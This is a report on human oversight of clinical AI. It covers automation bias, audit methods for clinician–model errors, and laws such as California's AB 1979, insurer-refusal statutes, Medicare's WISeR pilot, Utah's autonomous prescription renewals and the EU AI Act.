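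Routine use of AI may make some doctors worse at working without it, but the evidence does not show that this is common or lasting. The evidence also concerns spotting growths on a screen, so we cannot infer from it whether intensive-care doctors would become worse at judging when a patient might recover. A hospital could check its own doctors by having them work without the software on some days and comparing their results over time.

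### Which remedies researchers have tested

Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record a judgement before they see the AI's, which makes it possible to tell afterwards whether the AI led them to give up a right answer or correct a wrong one. All seven studies in the table above used this order, but the published counts don't show how the same clinicians would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first. The order may also explain why clinicians so often kept a wrong answer, since people can be reluctant to abandon a diagnosis they have just written down.

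The clinician's answer can also influence the AI. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a language model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore collect both before sharing either.

When the clinician and the model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would ask a second clinician to judge the case independently. They give an invented audit of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. If each case is a yes-or-no question and the second clinician settles 80% of the 140 disagreements correctly, 28 errors remain, plus the 15 cases in which the clinician and the model agreed on the wrong answer. The total of 43 is well below the model's 75 errors or the clinician's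 95. The plan's weakness is that nobody reviews the 15 shared errors. If the clinician and the model made mistakes independently, they would share only about seven, but some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues say they have not tested their proposals in practice.

Software can also abstain and pass a case to a person, as the eye-screening system did in its trial when it could not read an image. Amoei and colleagues mention that Dvijotham and colleagues trained a system in 2023 to decide when to defer to clinicians. Abstaining saves reviewers' time for the cases that most need it. But the software's confident errors still get through, and doctors who know they see only the difficult cases may pay less attention to the rest.

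Explaining the AI's output to reviewers does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes them trust wrong recommendations more, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Campagner and colleagues would prefer to tell clinicians how reliable the software is for the particular case, or to show them an alternative hypothesis.

Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians override the software, but notes that nobody has yet validated this as a measure of safety. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies and found override rates in only four, ranging from 12% to 38%. The rate alone is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how many overrides were correct. The invented reviewer overrides 85 of 1,000 outputs, and her rate would be 8.5% even if every override were wrong. An auditor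 would need the correct answers for both the outputs she overrode and those she accepted, which include the 60 errors she missed.

An audit is little help with decisions to withdraw life support, because the patient's death makes even a wrong forecast look correct. A hospital could instead test reviewers on the records of past patients, mixing those who recovered despite a very poor forecast with those who died despite full treatment. This would give a rough estimate of both *c* and *w* without putting anyone at risk, though doctors may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

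Limits on batch approval, in which a doctor accepts many outputs with one click, appear to be untested. The case for them is common sense, since a doctor who approves 50 recommendations at once has not reviewed any of them. A limit would at least make the hospital acknowledge how much staff time its promised human review takes. But it would not make a tired doctor read more carefully, and it could delay urgent treatment, so hospitals should still measure how many errors their doctors catch.

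### Oversight after the software goes live

Even a careful reviewer sees one patient at a time and so cannot detect some failures that are visible only across thousands of patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who received a false alert could dismiss it, but she could not know how many patients with sepsis had never triggered an alert.

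Hospitals may be doing little to look for such problems. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none described a formal way for them to keep overseeing the software after its launch. Yesil does not name the review, and his conclusion that oversight ends at launch is too strong. A hospital may monitor its software without describing this in a paper, and 12 studies are weak evidence about hospitals in general.

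The evidence better supports the more modest claim that nobody knows how best to carry out human review. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, argues that researchers should go beyond calling for monitoring and produce evidence on how to do it, including which results should lead a hospital to act. It also recommends measuring over-reliance and loss of skill alongside accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found a similar gap in 140 studies, most of which measured short-term performance on a task. Many discussed accountability and patient safety, but few tested either.

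Amoei and colleagues recommend comparing clinicians' and models' errors again after every major update, because a more accurate model can still make more errors in the cases that clinicians also get wrong. Suppose the old model made 75 errors in 1,000 cases, 15 of them in cases that the clinician also got wrong. A new version makes only 50 errors, but 30 of them are in cases that the clinician also gets wrong. The hospital would probably welcome the update, although it would double the number of patients with a mistake that neither the clinician nor the model could catch.

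Such comparisons need a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass their proposed test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the correct answer in 20,000 cases before the developer released another version. Several hospitals could pool their cases, but doctors at one may make different mistakes from doctors at another. Amoei and colleagues also want each hospital to name people with the power to pause the software, and a hospital can name them without waiting for an audit.

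## How laws reserve decisions for licensed people

Hospitals can decide who may overrule or pause their software, but some governments have begun to decide this by law. These laws take several approaches, which differ greatly in how much they allow software to do.

| What the law does | What it requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Protects professional judgement | A clinician must be able to disagree with the software | A clinician who always agrees |
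| Bans unlicensed practice by AI | A licensed person must perform certain tasks | Approval without much thought |
| Reserves refusals | A clinician must make any decision not to pay for care | Automatic approvals |
| Licenses limited autonomy | The software must stay within agreed limits | Decisions that no clinician sees beforehand |

California uses all of these except licensed autonomy, which Utah is trying out with repeat prescriptions.

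### California's AB 1979, clause by clause

According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), state law already allows only licensed human beings to practise medicine, and AI may not diagnose or treat patients. Doctors may use AI as a tool. They don't have to meet patients or talk to them in real time, as long as they meet the standard of care, meaning they do what a reasonably careful doctor would do in the same circumstances.

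AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds duties for hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices from 1 January 2027. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces, the first duty applies when a "clinical decision support system" has informed care. The hospital must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment".

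If Mrs Dekker were in California, this clause would protect her doctor's freedom to disagree with a forecast. It would not require the doctor to re-examine Mrs Dekker before acting on the forecast, or to record reasons for agreeing with it. It also would not give Mrs Dekker's daughter a right to object. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises the law under the heading "The Clinician Makes the Final Call". The heading overstates the law, because a clinician can keep the ability to decide without ever using it.

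The duty covers only AI, meaning software that infers from its input how to produce an output. In July the bill still covered any "automated decision system", a broader term that included statistical models. The change could exempt Kaiser's mental health questionnaire, which may not count as AI if it only adds up answers by a fixed rule.

The next clause bars a hospital from using AI to direct or guide unlicensed staff in work that legally requires a licence, so a care assistant could not make a nurse's decisions by following software. AI also may not "independently perform" such work. Trainees may still use these tools under supervision.

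The ban on guiding unlicensed staff protects patients from hospitals that want to replace nurses with cheaper workers. But it also rules out one way of helping people who live far from a doctor, and would still do so if trials showed that assistants using software gave good care.

How the ban on independent work affects the autonomous eye test described earlier, in which no clinician reads the images, is unclear. A California clinic that uses the test may be breaking the law if the test makes a diagnosis, but may be safe if it only identifies people who should see a specialist. A ventilator that adjusts its own oxygen raises a similar question, although a clinician can override its targets. The law does not define "independently" or "clinical function", so licensing boards and courts will have to work out what they mean.

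Both clauses apply to organisations that provide care, not to companies that advise the public directly. They would not apply if ChatGPT Health told Ms Adeyemi, the woman with asthma, to wait until morning. Another part of AB 1979 treats a business that offers a health chatbot to consumers as a health care provider, but only under the state's medical privacy law. That law protects what Ms Adeyemi types but does not improve the answer she gets. Hunton, another law firm, notes that such a business faces the same penalties as other providers for breaching confidentiality.

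The law also exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement, such as reminders. In April the bill expressly counted handovers between professionals and advice to patients leaving hospital as clinical decisions. The final text drops that list, which makes it harder to tell whether the main duty covers a summary of a patient's notes. Such a summary could affect the decision about Mrs Dekker's ventilator as much as a forecast could, even though it may look like paperwork.

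Enforcement is the weakest part of the bill. According to the Medical Board of California, the April version allowed civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) shows that the July version still specified penalties for hospitals and clinics. The final text makes doctors answerable to the state's medical boards and lets licensing boards seek a court order against unlicensed practice. It sets no penalty for a hospital that gives its doctors no time to disagree, though it leaves regulators' other powers intact.

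### What changed when "solely" disappeared

The main duty the bill would have placed on hospitals became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) collects the successive versions.

| Version | What the hospital had to do |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Not use AI for any activity that requires professional judgement |
| 9 April | Not use AI to replace professional judgement |
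| 23 April | Ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on the software's output, and that a professional exercised independent judgement when approving a decision based on it |
| June | Keep the ban on relying solely on software, but ensure only that the professional retained the ability to exercise judgement |
| 2 July | Take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional retained that ability |

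By July the bill also included a ban on AI performing licensed work independently. This is a poor substitute for the ban it had lost, on relying solely on software, because it applies only when software acts without a person. The lost ban would also have applied when a person approved the software's output but added nothing.

The two wordings differ most on batch approval. Suppose software recommends withdrawing life support from 50 patients, and a doctor accepts the whole list with one click without opening a record. Under the wording of 23 April, the hospital would have broken the law, because all 50 decisions would have rested solely on the software and nobody would have exercised judgement. Under the final wording, the hospital could argue that it had complied, because a licensed doctor approved every withdrawal and could have opened the records, so the software did not act independently.

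A regulator could reply that a doctor with ten minutes for 50 patients does not have the ability to judge each case. This is probably the best reading of "ability", but the law doesn't establish it. The law sets no minimum time per patient or maximum batch size, and it doesn't require hospitals to measure how many errors their doctors catch. The older rules would still apply, since a careful doctor would not stop a ventilator without reading the patient's record. But a board would probably investigate only after a complaint, by which time the patient might have died.

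Assemblymember Mia Bonta, the bill's author, said in a statement published by National Nurses United that good care requires "that we not rely exclusively on A.I." The law she secured does not ban exclusive reliance on AI.

Hospitals had lobbied hard against it. In May, Farouk (2026) argued for the California Hospital Association in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* that a hospital cannot "ensure" that a doctor uses independent judgement, because only the doctor can do that. This is a fair objection to making hospitals guarantee a doctor's judgement, and requiring "reasonable steps" answers it. It is a much weaker reason to drop the ban on relying solely on software, because hospitals control the staffing, deadlines and access to records that make independent judgement possible.

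Farouk also complained that the bill covered almost everything clinicians do with AI, from warnings that a patient is deteriorating to discharge summaries. He feared it would conflict with California's rules on sharing records, since hospitals would have to prove that clinicians were not relying solely on the tools that sort and display those records. That fear seems exaggerated, because a tool that shows a doctor the patient's history usually gives her more than a recommendation to base her decision on.

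The deleted ban might have achieved less than its supporters hoped. A doctor who glanced at one blood result could have said she did not rely solely on the software. Bonta herself cited a 2023 study in which advice from a biased model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%, and she concluded that having a human in the loop is no panacea. A rule about what a decision is based on is also hard to enforce unless clinicians record their own view before they see the software's output.

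California did adopt a similar rule for employment. Holland & Knight report that SB 947, which takes effect in July 2027, prevents employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based on software output alone. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence. But AB 1979 doesn't expressly require a doctor to have other evidence before withdrawing a patient's ventilator because of a software score.

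### The vetoed protection for clinicians who disagree

The ability to disagree is of little use to a nurse who expects to lose her job for it. Another bill, AB 2575, would have banned employers from retaliating against staff solely because they had overridden, or relied on, clinical decision support. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) contains the version that both houses passed. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, and a hospital could not have used a policy that staff must always accept the output as a defense.

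A coalition of hospitals, doctors and health plans opposed the bill, warning in a letter published by the California Hospital Association that it would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review or supervision. That would be dangerous if the software were right and the nurse wrong. But the version that reached the governor still required workers to meet the standard of care, stay within their professional role and follow their employer's other procedures. A nurse would have been protected from punishment for overriding the software, but could still have been punished for treating a patient carelessly.

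Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. According to Holland & Knight's summary, he thought the "solely based on" test was impractical and the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The objection about expertise has some force, though the bill said the commissioner did not have to decide whether a worker had met those standards. The test was weak because an employer who wants to punish a nurse can usually find a second reason, such as lateness. But that is a reason to strengthen the test rather than veto the bill, which would still have given nurses some protection.

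According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026), the June version of AB 2575 would also have given clinicians the right to ask their hospital for a list of its decision support systems and a summary of each one's intended use, known limits, training data and testing. The legislature dropped this provision before the final vote. SB 503, which Newsom signed, requires developers to give similar information to the organisations that use their systems. Hospitals will therefore know more about their software, but as Holland & Knight describe it, the law doesn't guarantee that the information reaches the doctor who has to decide whether to trust a particular forecast.

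### Who is liable when the software is wrong

AB 2575 would also have changed who can escape liability. California law already prevents a company that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the company may still try to blame the person who failed to stop the AI.

Suppose software recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, a nurse gives it and the patient dies. The developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override the recommendation was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the causal link between the developer's mistake and the death. If a court agreed, the developer would owe nothing. AB 2575 would have barred this argument but still let the developer argue that others shared the blame. A jury might then have held the developer 60% responsible, the hospital 25% and the nurse 15%.

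The veto still allows developers to make the argument, but they will not always win. The patient's family could reply that a developer who sells software on the promise that a clinician will check every output should expect busy staff to miss some of its errors. Research on automation bias would support that reply.

If a clinician follows bad advice from software, her liability depends on whether a careful colleague would have noticed the mistake, and if she rejects good advice, it depends on whether a careful colleague would have accepted it. She cannot use the software as a defence in either case. AB 2575 would not have changed that, because its liability rule did not apply to malpractice claims against individual clinicians.

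What counts as careful practice may change as software improves. A doctor who ignores a new and poorly tested tool today is probably safe from liability, but one who ignores a tool that nearly all her colleagues trust may not be. Like the endocrinologist described earlier, she may then follow the software for fear of being sued, and a law that only protects her ability to disagree does not reduce that fear.

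### When an insurer refuses to pay

If a patient cannot afford treatment, an insurer's refusal to pay for it can have the same effect as a doctor's refusal to provide it. Several American states now require insurers to have a person make these refusals, but their laws describe that person's task differently.

| Law | Who or what it restricts | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | Software used by health plans and insurers | It may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity; a competent licensed professional must decide |
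| Arizona's HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | The director must review each refusal based on medical necessity and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation |
| Texas's SB 815 | Automated systems used to review requests for care | They may not make a refusal "wholly or partly" |

The Texan wording looks strictest, but much depends on how "partly" is interpreted. If software recommends a refusal and a doctor agrees after reading the file, a patient could argue that the software partly made the decision, so the law bars software from even recommending refusals. An insurer would answer that the doctor made the whole decision, so the law allows software to recommend thousands of refusals, provided that a person signs each one.

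Arizona's law allows the medical director to receive recommendations but requires something more. A director can satisfy this requirement by glancing at the file, a weakness it shares with the similar test that California removed from AB 1979. SB 1120 is more specific, requiring a reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An auditor can at least check whether the reviewer opened the records that contain this information.

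Washington has a similar law, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*. Insurers there may not rely solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care when a doctor asks for approval in advance, and only a qualified health professional may make the final refusal.

These laws let insurers approve requests automatically. That is sensible, because a mistaken refusal can harm or kill a patient, while the usual result of a mistaken approval is wasted money.

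### Medicare's pilot in six states

State insurance laws generally do not govern traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some disabled people. In January 2026, Medicare began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the pilot, private companies use AI to help check whether selected treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, meet Medicare's rules.

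Officials say that the pilot will protect patients from unnecessary treatment and taxpayers from waste. They also say that licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision whenever a request fails to meet the rules, and that the pilot excludes emergency care. Critics object mainly that Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. If a company kept 10% of the savings, for example, it would earn $2,000 by refusing a $20,000 implant and nothing by approving it. Officials reply that the companies' pay also depends on quality measures. Whether that offsets the incentive to refuse depends on how much a wrongful refusal costs the company and how often anyone discovers it.

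The promise about clinicians can be true even if they contribute very little. Suppose the software recommends refusing 1,000 requests, and clinicians sign 990 of the refusals. A clinician made every final decision, but these figures don't show whether the software was nearly always right or the clinicians barely read the requests. Medicare could find out by asking other doctors to judge a random sample of these requests without seeing the software's recommendations. It could then publish how often those doctors would have approved the treatment.

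A promise about refusals also does not cover delay. If software keeps prompting a doctor for more records, her patient may spend another month in pain even though no one has refused the treatment. California's SB 1120 restricts delays caused by software, but California is not in the pilot. Arizona, Texas and Washington are, and their residents with traditional Medicare may not realize that their state's limits on AI refusals do not protect them.

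### Licensing software to act alone

Utah has taken almost the opposite approach to California's. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement that allowed software from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The agreement covered about 190 common drugs but excluded some riskier ones, such as drugs for pain and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

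Under the agreement, doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they took effect. After that, the software could issue renewals in that class without a doctor's approval. A clinic that did the same in California would probably break AB 1979's ban on AI performing licensed work, because a prescription requires an appropriate prior examination and a medical reason.

Having doctors review the first 250 renewals is a good way to find common mistakes, but it could miss rare ones. Even if the doctors found no dangerous errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. The results also depend on how carefully the doctors look. And a drug that was safe for the first 250 patients could harm a later one whose kidneys had begun to fail since her last blood test.

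There is still a good case for starting with prescription renewals. The software mainly has to detect whether anything has changed since a doctor chose the drug. Many patients also come to harm when they run out of tablets because they can't get an appointment. If the software misses a problem, a pharmacist or the patient may notice it before the next renewal, whereas nobody can correct a mistaken withdrawal of life support.

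A licence of this kind is also easier to supervise than a general promise of human judgement, because the state can list the permitted drugs, require reports of harm and end the agreement if the results are poor. AB 1979 has no comparable way to permit an autonomous system that proves safer than the available staff, unless the system's task turns out not to require a licence.

### Human oversight in the European Union

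The EU AI Act treats emergency triage software as high-risk. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and hospitals must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties, so hospitals do not yet have to comply.

The Act is more specific than AB 1979 about what oversight involves. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. A triage nurse would therefore need both a button to reject the software's output and knowledge of its weaknesses, such as a tendency to underrate asthma attacks.

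But the Act doesn't require a nurse to approve every patient's place in the queue. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a hospital might argue that one nurse could watch a screen for the whole waiting room. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for emergency triage, although a patient whom the software wrongly places at the back of the queue may die before being treated.
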